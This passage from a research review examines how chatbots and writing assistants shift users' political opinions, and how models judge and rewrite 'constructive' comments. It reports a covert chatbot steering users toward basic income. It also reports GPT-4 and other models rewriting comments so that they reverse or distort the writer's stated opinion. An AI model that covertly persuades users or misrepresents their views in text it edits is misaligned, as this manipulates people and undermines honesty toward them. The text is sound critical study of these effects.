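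The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the people with the modified chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the platform. But adjusting for this raises the estimated effect to only 0.068 standard deviations. The effect also did not grow over the weekly surveys. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring up basic income had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it few, but their views did not shift more.

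The effect may have faded. The shift was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the previous seven days. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this as cause and effect, because people who had recently discussed jobs or money may differ from the others in other ways.

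A smaller experiment on the same platform suggests that a shift can last longer when people discuss a subject directly. Before the main study, the researchers paid participants to talk with the chatbot about social media, the subject Jakesch and colleagues had used. The chatbot presented a favourable view to some participants and a balanced one to others. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of the original. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* also reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. Both results make it plausible that a shift from autocomplete could last for weeks, but they come from people talking with a chatbot, not writing their own text.

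### Why a writing tool may differ from a chatbot

The covert chatbot needed a suitable point in the conversation to bring up basic income, and it mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. A writing assistant doesn't need one, because someone writing a comment on basic income has already raised the subject. Its suggestions can address the exact point the person is about to make, and can appear several times in a few minutes.

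The assistant's words can also become part of the user's own text. A chatbot user can read a remark about basic income and move on, whereas a commenter who accepts a suggestion has argued for its position, perhaps in public and under their own name. That gives dissonance and self-perception more chance to change the commenter's view. The influence may also be harder to spot than a chatbot's. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely than others to say that it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it.

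In other ways, a chatbot has the advantage over a short autocomplete suggestion, which has little room for evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat skilled human persuaders largely by supplying more information, faster. Coached human experts could match an AI restricted to human speed and message length. A covert chatbot also has limited room for evidence. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation.

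The shift of about 0.2 standard deviations in the 2023 autocomplete experiment is six times the covert chatbot's 0.034, but much of the gap could come from timing. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people right after they wrote about the subject, while many of the chatbot users had not seen an argument about basic income for days or weeks. The chatbot's effect among people with a recent opening, 0.099, is a closer comparison and about half the autocomplete effect. The two studies also covered different subjects.

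Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments overstate the risk from chatbots because they guarantee a persuasive conversation that rarely happens in ordinary use. In the autocomplete experiments, researchers similarly chose the subject and asked everyone to write about it, whereas people in a real political thread write by choice. Velez and colleagues expect users who bring up politics with a chatbot to care more about it than most people, and therefore to be harder to persuade. The same is probably true of people who comment on political threads.

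## What people and models count as a constructive comment

In the autocomplete experiments, researchers chose which side the assistant would favour. A tool that offers to make a comment more constructive has no assigned side, but it favours some ways of arguing over others. Which ones it favours depends on how researchers defined "constructive" and how closely the model's use of the word matches people's.

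### Asking readers

In *Constructive Language in News Comments*, Kolhatkar and Taboada (2017) based their definition of "constructive" on an online survey, requesting 100 answers about what the word means for news comments. Respondents praised comments that give evidence, add a new perspective or ask an informed question. Their examples of non-constructive comments included unsupported opinions, personal attacks, "emotional reactions" and comments that dismiss the terms of the debate.

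*The SFU Opinion and Comments Corpus*, by Kolhatkar, Wu and colleagues, defines a constructive comment as one that aims at civil dialogue, is relevant to the article and does not merely try to provoke an emotional response. Such a comment usually makes specific points and supports them with evidence.

Crowd workers then applied this definition to 1,121 comments from a Canadian newspaper, *The Globe and Mail*, and rated how toxic each comment was, meaning how likely it was to offend or cause distress. About 18% of the constructive comments were at least mildly toxic, compared with 21% of the others. One commenter called Donald Trump a "racist buffoon" and Hillary Clinton "ethically challenged", then urged the parties to nominate a better woman next time. All three raters found this comment toxic, and two also found it constructive. Constructiveness is usually defined as argument combined with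 politeness, but these ratings suggest that politeness matters less to readers than that definition implies. The newspaper had already removed the worst comments, so the ratings do not show how readers would judge open abuse.

### From labels to automatic scores

*Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) collected more detailed judgements of 12,000 comments from the same newspaper to find out what raters respond to. Three to five people read each comment and its article. They marked whether the comment offered things such as evidence, a solution or a personal story, and whether it had faults such as sarcasm or irrelevance. Then they judged whether it was constructive overall.

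A statistical model of these judgements gives each quality a weight. Encouraging dialogue (0.77) and offering a solution (0.74) counted most in a comment's favour. A personal story (0.53) counted nearly as much as evidence (0.58). Lack of substance (−1.17) counted three times as heavily against a comment as disrespect (−0.39).

Raters were also more likely to call a comment constructive if they agreed with it (a correlation of 0.56). This could put minority viewpoints at a disadvantage, since most raters would disagree with them. To check how far the label depends on a rater's own opinion, the researchers compared one rater who agreed with a comment and one who disagreed with it. The two gave the same label 81% of the time, so the label reflects more than whether a rater shares the commenter's view. But after a correction for chance, these pairs scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 means raters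 always match, compared with 0.71 for raters in the whole collection, so raters may still be somewhat biased against unpopular opinions.

The researchers trained classifiers to predict the raters' labels from one kind of feature at a time, such as length, connectives like "therefore", or reasoning verbs like "cause". Four simple measures of length predicted the labels best, with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.76 for argument words and 0.67 for toxicity scores. Length worked less well on comments from other news sites (0.82), and a writer could easily make a comment rate as more constructive by padding it.

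Shahid and colleagues used similar features in their study of Indian and American participants, and added politeness markers such as greetings and thanks. To measure readability they used the SMOG index:

SMOG = 1.043 × √(30 × long words / sentences) + 3.13

The index estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs. A three-sentence comment scores 8.8 if it has three long words (words of three or more syllables) and 14.6 if it has twelve. Shahid and colleagues treat a high score as a feature of constructive writing and describe high-scoring texts as more readable, but a higher score means a text is harder to read. Their list of features also leaves out personal stories, which the raters of the newspaper comments valued almost as much as evidence.

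Platforms can use automatic scores to decide which comments readers see first. Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity*, tested this for Google's Jigsaw unit with 460 American news readers. Under a political opinion piece, readers shown the ten comments with the highest constructiveness scores rated the comment section as less hostile, more informative and more trustworthy than readers shown the newspaper's own selection. Putting personal stories first made no significant difference there, and some readers saw "a lot of emotion" or "bias" in them. Personal stories did make the comments under a restaurant guide seem more informative.

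*Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) defines constructive comments differently, as those that disapprove of hostility or support its targets. Under this definition, a comment can be both hateful and constructive. Calling someone racist counts as constructive only if the writer explains why. A high "constructiveness" score can therefore mean different things in different studies.

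### What GPT-4 preferred, and what people preferred

The first phase of the study by Shahid and colleagues tested whether a model and people apply the word "constructive" in the same way. The researchers started from a theory in cultural psychology that people in individualistic countries such as the United States prefer *logical* arguments, which go step by step toward one conclusion. Under the theory, people in collectivist countries such as India prefer *dialectical* arguments, which weigh several views and seek a middle ground.

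The researchers had GPT-4 write comments in a logical style and a dialectical style, replying to hostile Reddit threads about gay people and Muslims. They then asked 230 crowd workers to identify the styles, and replaced comments until they had 64 that most workers classified correctly. Next, 103 new participants in India and the United States each saw four pairs of comments. The comments in a pair answered the same thread from the same stance, one in each style. Participants picked the more constructive comment and ticked their reasons, and GPT-4 did the same task.

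The paper gives an example of each style from the position of a supporter of same-sex marriage. The logical comment argues that laws restricting LGBTQ+ rights "have real consequences, not imagined grievances". It cites bans on gender-affirming care and concludes that equal rights are a matter of legal fairness. The dialectical comment says that some people find the advocacy "overly forceful" while others see it as a response to real struggles, and it recommends "balancing personal freedoms with respectful dialogue". A reader could easily think its author was undecided.

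GPT-4 chose the dialectical comment in 84% of pairs, and people chose it in 68%. Americans chose it slightly more often (73%) than Indians (65%), contrary to the cultural theory.

The paper describes GPT-4 as "2.46 times more likely" than people to choose the dialectical comment, but 2.46 is a ratio of odds, not of frequencies:

GPT-4: 84 / 16 = 5.25

People: 68 / 32 = 2.13

Odds ratio: 5.25 / 2.13 = 2.46

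GPT-4 chose the dialectical comment 84% of the time and people chose it 68% of the time, so GPT-4 chose it 1.24 times as often. It could not have chosen it 2.46 times as often, because that would be 167% of the time.

Of the reasons people ticked, 23% were about solutions, 21% about logic and facts, and 18% each about balance and politeness. GPT-4 cited balance (25%) and politeness (24%) more often than people did. The researchers call this a small effect, and people's reasons were split almost evenly across the five options. GPT-4's choices seem to exaggerate a preference that people also had.

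It is less clear what that preference was for. In another example, both comments are supposed to be critical of Islam. The logical one blames Islamic society for extremism and calls on it to reform, while the dialectical one urges people to oppose extremism instead of Muslims. Anyone who preferred the second may have preferred its opinion. The logical comment also starts sentence after sentence with words like "Frankly", "Manifestly" and "Evidently", which might put off even readers who like logical arguments. These problems affected GPT-4 and the participants alike, so they do not explain the gap between them. But the statistical test treated GPT-4's 454 choices as independent, although they were repeated answers from one model about the same 64 comments. This makes the gap less certain than the very small p-value suggests.

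The larger limitation is that the researchers tested only GPT-4, a 2023 model. They point out that Llama 2 and Alpaca, two other 2023 models, also write in a polite, middle-ground manner, but newer models may weigh these qualities differently.

### Newer models as judges

Researchers do use newer models to judge discussions, but mostly with other measures. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) used Google's Gemma 4 to score chat messages on seven qualities, including justification, respect for counterarguments and efforts to build consensus. The researchers compared its scores with those of a second model and had people check 108 messages. *From DQI to C-DQI* (2026) relies more on models, and treats agreement among several of them as evidence that a set of scoring rules is reliable.

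Human and machine discussions can also have similar average scores but differ in how much their scores vary. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), groups of language models discussed issues in 1,320 sessions and averaged 2.94 on AQuA, an automatic measure of deliberation, while the human comparison group averaged 2.98. But the humans' scores varied more than three times as much, with a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for the models.

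Agreement among models is weak evidence if they share the same error. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) found one such shared error by comparing models' toxicity labels with human ratings of 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that people had rated non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. The figures for a single human rater were 6% and 10%.

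Haiku flagged more comments overall than people did, which could account for part of the difference. So the researchers also made each model flag the same share of comments as the human raters. All seven models still flagged non-toxic comments that used at least four second-person words, such as "you" and "your", at 3.3 to 5.1 times the rate for comments with none. The most likely explanation is that "you" often appears in insults, so the models treat it as a sign of hostility even where there is none.

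This error matters in a discussion because people say "you" when they answer each other. Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of those that started a thread contained a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku's labels therefore made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points per level of reply, while the human ratings showed it falling slightly, by 0.12 points. When the researchers rewrote "you" in the third person in a sample of comments, about two thirds of the false rise disappeared. Showing Haiku the comment being answered made the false rise larger.

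The study covered toxicity labelling and did not examine constructiveness or writing advice. But many systems for improving comments depend on a toxicity score, and Google's Perspective, which has long supplied the standard one, closes at the end of 2026. If developers replace it with a language model, people could get a warning for disagreeing directly with someone but not for writing in general terms.

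### Whose way of arguing counts

Even a tool that matched the average rater perfectly could put some people at a disadvantage. Carstens and Friess (2024), in *AI Within Online Discussions*, make this argument about tools meant to bring online discussion closer to the ideals of deliberative democracy, the theory that citizens should settle public questions by exchanging reasons as equals. But in *AI and Deliberation*, a review of 171 articles, Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025) found that most of the research aimed to make discussions more rational and civil. Few researchers worked on equal participation or on getting people to respond to each other.

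Carstens and Friess argue that developers also simplify the ideals they do pursue. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work underlies much of the theory, understood rational discussion as a cooperative search for truth in which speakers defend their claims with reasons. Software usually reduces this to argument mining, which finds claims and the premises that support them. Some of these programs discard stories and questions as non-arguments. Developers simplify civility too, mostly by detecting name-calling and vulgar words, although theorists disagree about whether mere rudeness is uncivil.

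Detectors make more mistakes with some groups' language than with others', and developers usually respond to this unfairness by improving the training data. Carstens and Friess think this is necessary but not enough. A detector that recognised formal arguments equally well in everyone's writing would still favour people with practice at making them, who often have more education. If a site always highlights formal arguments, people who would have told a story may also decide not to post.

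Carstens and Friess also argue that developers who ignore these effects show "objectionable indifference", because the effects are foreseeable and ignoring them treats the exclusion of disadvantaged people as unimportant. A developer might reply that software companies did not cause unequal education and that tools would become too hard to build. Carstens and Friess answer that developers already accept extra work to reduce bias in training data, and that some tools should not be built.

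Scholars made the underlying criticism before this software existed. Lynn Sanders argued in 1997 that deliberation favours people who are "more learned and practiced in making arguments", and gives others a democratic-sounding reason to dismiss those who express themselves differently. In books published in 1990 and 2000, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young made the related argument that the ideal of calm, orderly debate reflects the habits of white middle-class men but is treated as neutral, so other people's speech seems too emotional even when they have good reason to be angry. She also defended disruptive protest as a way for groups with little power to get their concerns onto the political agenda.

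Someone might reply to a thread about immigration: "You weren't there when they painted 'go home' on my father's shop. I was nine. Damn right I'm angry." The comment offers first-hand testimony, a kind of evidence. But it is 19 words long, has no connectives or reasoning verbs, and gets the lowest possible SMOG score because it has no words of three or more syllables. It also contains "you" and a swear word, which could raise its toxicity score. A tool for making comments more constructive might well start by removing the anger.

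Carstens and Friess did not measure how often tools exclude people in this way, so their case rests on argument and earlier research. The ratings of news comments only partly support it. The raters valued personal stories and did not penalise provocation much, but the readers in the original survey had listed emotional reactions as non-constructive, and Saltz and colleagues' participants distrusted stories about politics. The criticism applies most clearly to automatic features, which can leave out the personal stories that raters valued and give higher scores for long words instead.

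### The deliberative reply

Deliberative democrats have responded by widening their idea of deliberation. In what some of them call "type II" deliberation, people can also contribute through stories, humour, testimony and emotion. A story can serve as an argument if it shows what a policy does to someone, so on this view the comment about the shop belongs in the discussion.

A tool that excludes people also arguably violates deliberative ideals, because Habermas's account of good discussion rules out pressure that silences participants. Friess and a co-author defined civility as treating everyone as an equal who may speak "in his or her own manner". By that definition, a filter that drives away people who swear or tell stories makes a discussion less civil.

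Carstens and Friess accept much of this reply. They want developers to adapt deliberative norms to the setting and to involve the people a tool might exclude. University staff discussing new rules for PhD students can reasonably expect formal arguments from each other, but a public thread draws people with very different educational backgrounds.

The wider definition accommodates storytelling more easily than protest, because a story can support a position within a debate, while a protester may think the debate is about the wrong question. Readers in the 2017 survey counted dismissing the terms of debate as non-constructive, so a tool based on their judgement will steer such a protester back toward the question everyone else is discussing. A designer could avoid this by letting people ask for help with clarity or evidence without also asking for balance.

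## How rewriting changes the opinion a comment expresses

In the second phase of their study, Shahid and colleagues tested their GPT-4 rewriting tool, which let people choose the kind of help they wanted. Only 12% of the options people selected were for a middle ground. But a rewrite can change the opinion a comment expresses even if the writer only wanted better wording.

### Three kinds of change

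Suppose someone writes: "Raising the minimum wage is idiotic. It'll close half the shops on my street."

*Softening* keeps the position but expresses it less harshly or less firmly, as in "I doubt that raising the minimum wage is wise, because it could close shops on my street." *Neutralising* removes the position, as in "Raising the minimum wage would help some workers and hurt some shops." *Pushing to one side* moves all comments toward the same answer, whatever their writers think. A model that pushes toward a higher minimum wage would make an opponent's comment sound milder, or even supportive, and a supporter's comment sound more enthusiastic.

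If a model's rewrite of a comment opposing the minimum wage is milder than the original, the model may tone down every strong opinion or only opposition to the minimum wage. Researchers often can't tell which from a single rewrite, so they have to give the model comments from both sides.

### Comments rewritten by GPT-4

In the experiment by Shahid and colleagues, 51 people wrote 102 comments with the rewriting tool, and 52 people wrote 104 comments alone. The tool's users had to draft at least 20 words before asking for help, and everyone was asked to write a final comment of at least 50 words.

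Writers used GPT-4's text in 87 comments. Between the draft and the final version, these comments grew from an average of 49 words to 73. Their toxicity score fell from 0.18 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their automated sentiment score, which rates how positive or negative the words are on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.12 to 0.67.

Part of the change arises because the researchers compared unfinished drafts with finished comments. People who wrote alone averaged 75 words in India and 68 in the United States, about the same as the final comments of people who used the tool. The unaided comments scored higher for politeness (about 15.6, compared with 12.6), but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper gives no sentiment or toxicity scores for the unaided comments, so some of the improvement in tone might have happened without GPT-4.

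A comment can become more positive in tone without changing its opinion. For example, "I'm proud that our country protects traditional marriage" is positive in tone but opposes same-sex marriage. The researchers therefore also read the rewrites and found 12 cases (12.7%) in which GPT-4 had changed the writer's opinion, especially when the writer held a mixed position. The paper does not give the total used to calculate this percentage. Twelve cases would be 11.8% of all 102 comments, or 13.8% of the 87 that used GPT-4's text.

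Writers accepted 62% of the suggestions as offered, edited 9%, asked for a new version of 11% and rejected 13%. Some who accepted a suggestion liked the softer tone. One American said it was nice to "remove some emotional substance when it is not needed". Others found the text "too moderate" or "politically correct". Those who edited it tended to put some of the negativity back. Across ten edits, the average sentiment score fell from 0.78 to 0.21 and toxicity rose from 0.08 to 0.11.

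### A position with two parts

One Indian participant wanted society to respect gay people and protect their rights, but strongly opposed legalising same-sex marriage, and said both in the draft. GPT-4 kept the first point but rewrote the comment to support legalising same-sex marriage.

The software's description of the writer to GPT-4 may have contributed. The survey asked for views on same-sex marriage, but the published prompt template describes what the participant thinks of "homophobia". This participant could have opposed both homophobia and same-sex marriage. A description that included only their opposition to homophobia would have given GPT-4 little indication that they also opposed same-sex marriage.

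GPT-4's training is another possible cause. People who write in defence of gay people's rights usually support same-sex marriage too, so a model that predicts likely text may add the second opinion to a comment that expresses only the first. This could happen to anyone with an unusual combination of views, even if each view is common on its own.

A scale from "against" to "in favour" also describes this participant badly. Averaging strong support for gay people's rights with strong opposition to same-sex marriage would give the same middle score as being undecided. A rewriting tool could instead list the claims it finds in a draft and ask the writer to confirm them before it changes the wording.

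GPT-4 changed a comment by another Indian participant, who thought that Islam incites extremism. It replaced a description of Muslims as "hardcore" with "deep-seated religious commitment", which made the criticism sound almost like praise. The participant had also called for a uniform civil code, a single set of family laws for all religions, to end an exemption that allows Muslims multiple marriages. GPT-4 instead wrote about including the exemption in the code, which is the opposite proposal.

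Both participants noticed what had happened. The paper does not say how many of the 12 changed comments their writers went on to submit.

### What readers preferred

Shahid and colleagues then showed 157 other people pairs of comments that replied to the same thread and took the same stance, and asked which comment was more constructive. Readers chose a comment written entirely by GPT-4 over one that a person had written alone in 74% of 141 pairs, and chose a co-written comment over an unaided one in 64% of 401 pairs. They chose GPT-4's comment over a co-written one in 55% of 185 pairs, which was not significantly different from an even split.

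The paper says that readers were "8.51 times more likely" to choose GPT-4's comment than the unaided one, and 3.19 times more likely to choose the co-written one. These numbers are too high because the calculation counts every pair twice. A 74% preference in 141 pairs means that readers chose GPT-4's comment about 105 times and the human one 36 times:

105 / 36 = 2.9

The statistical test in the paper has a sample size of 282, which is twice 141. It treats "chose GPT-4's comment" and "did not choose the human comment" as separate observations, although they are the same decision. Dividing the odds for one comment by the odds for the other then squares the true ratio:

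(105 / 36) / (36 / 105) = 2.9² = 8.5

Readers therefore chose GPT-4's comment 2.9 times as often as the human one. For co-written comments, the same correction reduces the figure from 3.19 to 1.8. Counting pairs twice also makes the results look more certain than they are, but both preferences are strong enough that they are still unlikely to be due to chance.

The readers had not seen the drafts, so they could not judge whether a co-written comment matched its author's opinion. A rewrite that reversed that opinion could win as easily as one that preserved it. The comments GPT-4 wrote by itself in the first phase did not represent anyone's opinion.

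### Essays that take no side

GPT-4 prefers comments that weigh several views, so it might make opinions more neutral when it rewrites comments. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that people who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutrally. They asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" and randomly assigned 45 to write without a chatbot. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked.

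The researchers classed 28 of those 55 as light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with the chatbot, and the other 27 as heavy users. Twelve people chose not to generate any of their essay with it. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-4o, to classify each essay's answer as yes, no or neither.

The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if, for example, 40 in 100 unaided essays were neutral, about 68 in 100 essays by heavy users would be neutral.

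The researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but people with access decided how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral essay without it. One light user, for instance, gave the chatbot a draft that already said the answer "may depend" on other things in a person's life. The chatbot improved the wording, and the final essay still said that it depends.

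Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, although it would dilute any effect of heavy use. A stronger test would first ask everyone for their opinion, then randomly assign some people to have the model write most of their essay. The researchers could then check whether each essay matched the opinion its author had given.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone. Their satisfaction with a text is therefore weak evidence that it expresses what they think.

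Help from a model can also make people sound more opinionated. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which were written with AI, and judged what the writers were like. Writers seemed more opinionated, more competent and more positive when they used AI.

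The two studies used different measures and different tasks. Abdulhai and colleagues recorded which side an essay took, whereas Röttger and colleagues asked how the writer came across, and an essay can sound confident without taking a side. People who write a political opinion usually give the model a position to work from, while heavy users of the chatbot left much of the essay to it. A model may strengthen a clear opinion and supply a neutral one where the writer has not stated any.

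Writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues objected to many of the distortions, but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions that writers disliked, people accepted their text less often. A company that judges its writing tool by how many suggestions people accept would therefore have little reason to reduce these distortions.

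### How models edit finished essays

Heavy users of the chatbot may not have cared much about their essays. To test a more careful use of models, Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving feedback from a human expert. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

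The researchers measured changes in meaning with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distance between the embeddings of a draft and its revision shows how much the text changed, and the direction shows whether different essays changed in similar ways. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and mostly went in the same direction, whichever model made them.

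The common direction in the embeddings could reflect changes in style rather than opinion. The models also made the essays more formal, and when asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and used many more adjectives. The evidence that the models favoured self-driving cars comes mainly from examples. In one, GPT-5 mini revised an introduction that listed the arguments for and against the cars, replacing most of the objections with a remark that the technology is "imperfect".

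The researchers report that essays shifted in a common direction even when the models were supposed to make only minimal edits or correct the grammar. But the "minimal" instruction told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, which is a request for a full rewrite. When told to revise for grammar, GPT-5 mini and Gemini moved the essays only about a tenth to a fifth as far as with the "minimal" instruction.

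The results of the grammar test are also harder to interpret because the expert feedback included advice on claims and evidence. On one set of embeddings, grammar edits moved the essays about three times as far when the models had the feedback as when they did not. Some of the change may therefore come from the advice on content. A person who asks only for grammar corrections, without such feedback, should expect a smaller shift.

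An edit can seriously change a draft's meaning even when the embedding distance between them is small. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, but added "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit reverses the student's reason and turns a doubt about the cars into a matter of timing, yet the two versions would have similar embeddings because they use nearly the same words.

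### Posts pushed to one side

The experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues is better suited to detecting a push to one side, because it used texts from both supporters and opponents. The researchers took Twitter posts on six topics and sentences from the web on eight, for a total of 13 topics because abortion was in both sets. They asked the nine models to improve the posts, polish them or make them more engaging, and to turn the sentences into posts. The models were always instructed to keep the user's voice and meaning.

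Telling a model to preserve the writer's voice doesn't always work. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), models given this instruction still removed words that link causes to effects when they rewrote personal stories.

To score a post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), Tsirtsis and colleagues compared its embedding with two others. One was the average embedding of texts that people had labelled as supportive, and the other was the average for texts labelled as opposed:

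score = e^(F/T) / (e^(F/T) + e^(A/T))

F is the post's similarity to the average supportive text, A is its similarity to the average opposing text, and T controls how sharply the score responds to a difference between them. A post equally similar to both gets 0.5. The researchers combined five such scores, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The combined score put 87% of the Twitter posts on the correct side.

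Directional bias is the average score after rewriting minus the average score before. The invented scores in the table, for one opponent and one supporter, show how this measure distinguishes a push from the other two kinds of change.

| | Opponent's post | Supporter's post | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |
| Softened | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Neutralised | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
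| Pushed toward "in favour" | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

If a model softens or neutralises comments on both sides equally, the effects cancel out in the average. Any bias that remains in the average shows that the model changes the two sides' comments differently.

The researchers found such a bias for most combinations of model and topic. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved Twitter posts, it shifted them toward "in favour" on abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and toward "against" on atheism.

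Partisan bias does not easily explain why the models favoured both Clinton and Trump. The models may tend to make posts more positive about whatever they discuss, but that would not obviously explain the results for the death penalty. All nine models turned between 11% and 23% of the arguments for it into posts against it, and only 0.3% to 2.2% the other way.

The score can also rise just because a post becomes clearer. One feminist wrote sarcastically that wanting a better world "makes me ugly". Llama 3.1 8B rewrote this as a proud statement of support for equality, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97, but the author's original opinion may have been just as strong. If the models had only made posts clearer, however, opponents' scores would have fallen toward 0 and the average would have changed little.

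### Posts that changed sides

The main analysis left out rewrites that took the opposite side from the original comment, because the researchers thought users would be unlikely to share them. They reported these cases separately. The table compares Gemma 3 12B with GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the experiment.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
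|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | under 1% | 19% | under 1% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | under 1% |
| Abortion (Twitter posts) | 17% | 2% | 6% | under 1% |
| Donald Trump | 8% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Death penalty | under 1% | 22% | 2% | 11% |

Some of these changes are probably scoring errors, since the combined score puts only 82% of posts about feminism on the correct side. But random errors would not go so heavily in one direction. The problem also varies a great deal between models. GPT-5.6 Luna changed fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, though it still turned almost one in five posts against feminism into posts in favour.

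The examples suggest that models often fail to preserve an opinion expressed through sarcasm or hostility. One person mocked climate warnings with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B rewrote this as sincere alarm, cited new research on Arctic ice and changed the hashtag to "#ClimateAction". Another person asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. Qwen3 32B replaced this with praise for the experience of older women, and the score for supporting Clinton rose from 0.04 to 0.99.

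The Clinton post's only argument was an insult, so removing the insult also removed the post's opposition. Softening can therefore favor the supporters of something when its opponents tend to be ruder, because a model that applied the same standard of politeness to everyone would change more of the opponents' posts.

Leaving out posts that changed sides makes sense if writers check each rewrite carefully. The two participants who complained about GPT-4 did check, but some people in the autocomplete research accepted text before reading all of it. The experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues involved no users, so it cannot show how many of the posts that changed sides people would have published.

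### Stated opinions and the exception of atheism

People often test a model for bias by asking for its opinion. To see whether these opinions predict how a model edits, Tsirtsis and colleagues had each model complete a sentence for each topic, such as "Regarding abortion, I believe that...". They scored the answers the same way as the posts.

The correlation between a model's stated opinion on a topic and its bias when editing was .41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Stated opinions therefore account for only about 17% of the variation in editing bias (.41 squared). A model that gives a balanced answer about gun control could still push users' posts about it toward one side when editing them.

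The models expressed positive opinions of atheism when asked, but tended to shift posts against it when rewriting them. One reason may be what counts as a post "against atheism" in the data, which includes a Bible passage and a joke by someone who keeps being asked about becoming a vicar. Gemma 3 27B made the joke more devout by adding a request for prayers, and the joke's score fell from 0.23 to 0.06.

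Posts in favour of atheism often mock religion or argue against it, so making them more uplifting can remove their point. One writer argued that God is impossible because miracles are impossible. Llama 3.1 8B turned this into a warning against limiting God's power. A model that tends to make text more inspiring could therefore favour religion even if it describes atheism favourably.

### Writing help before the Swedish election

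An editing tool starts with the user's position, but people also ask models to write about an issue without stating their own. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, studied such requests before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They took 107 policy proposals, such as a tax on aviation or a third legal gender, from popular online voting guides and combined them with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay or a short blog post. They worded each request neutrally, positively or negatively. Six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, produced 148,302 responses in Swedish.

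ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often than the other models. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions, and Grok differed most, on topics such as migration, crime and gender. Someone who asks for a blog post on migration could therefore get a different argument depending on which company's model the platform uses.

All six models took positions closest to those of the Social Democrats, the largest party on the left. But after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model remained significantly closer to one party than to another. Eight parties make 28 pairs to compare for each model, so a few would look different by chance. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that no model clearly preferred a party, and that a model's position depends on the issue and the task.

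This fits the mixed pattern in the edited posts, where models favoured both Clinton and Trump but had a clear slant on feminism and the death penalty. A model's slants on different issues can cancel out when it is compared with whole party programmes, but someone writing about a single issue is still exposed to the model's slant on that issue.

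## Whether people come to hold the views a model calls constructive

No published study appears to have measured people's opinions before and after a model advised them to make a comment more constructive. Shahid and colleagues, who raised the worry about algorithmic conformity, asked people for their opinions only before the advice. Research on this kind of advice often measures other outcomes. *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (2026), for example, reports two experiments on online negotiations that examined whether people accepted a model's advice and how recipients saw the messages.

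The closest evidence, from experiments on politeness, humility and curiosity, suggests that advice on tone changes how people argue without changing their position on the issue. But some of these experiments did not measure people's positions afterwards, and none tested advice to seek a middle ground, which is the kind most likely to affect an opinion.

### Politer messages about gun laws

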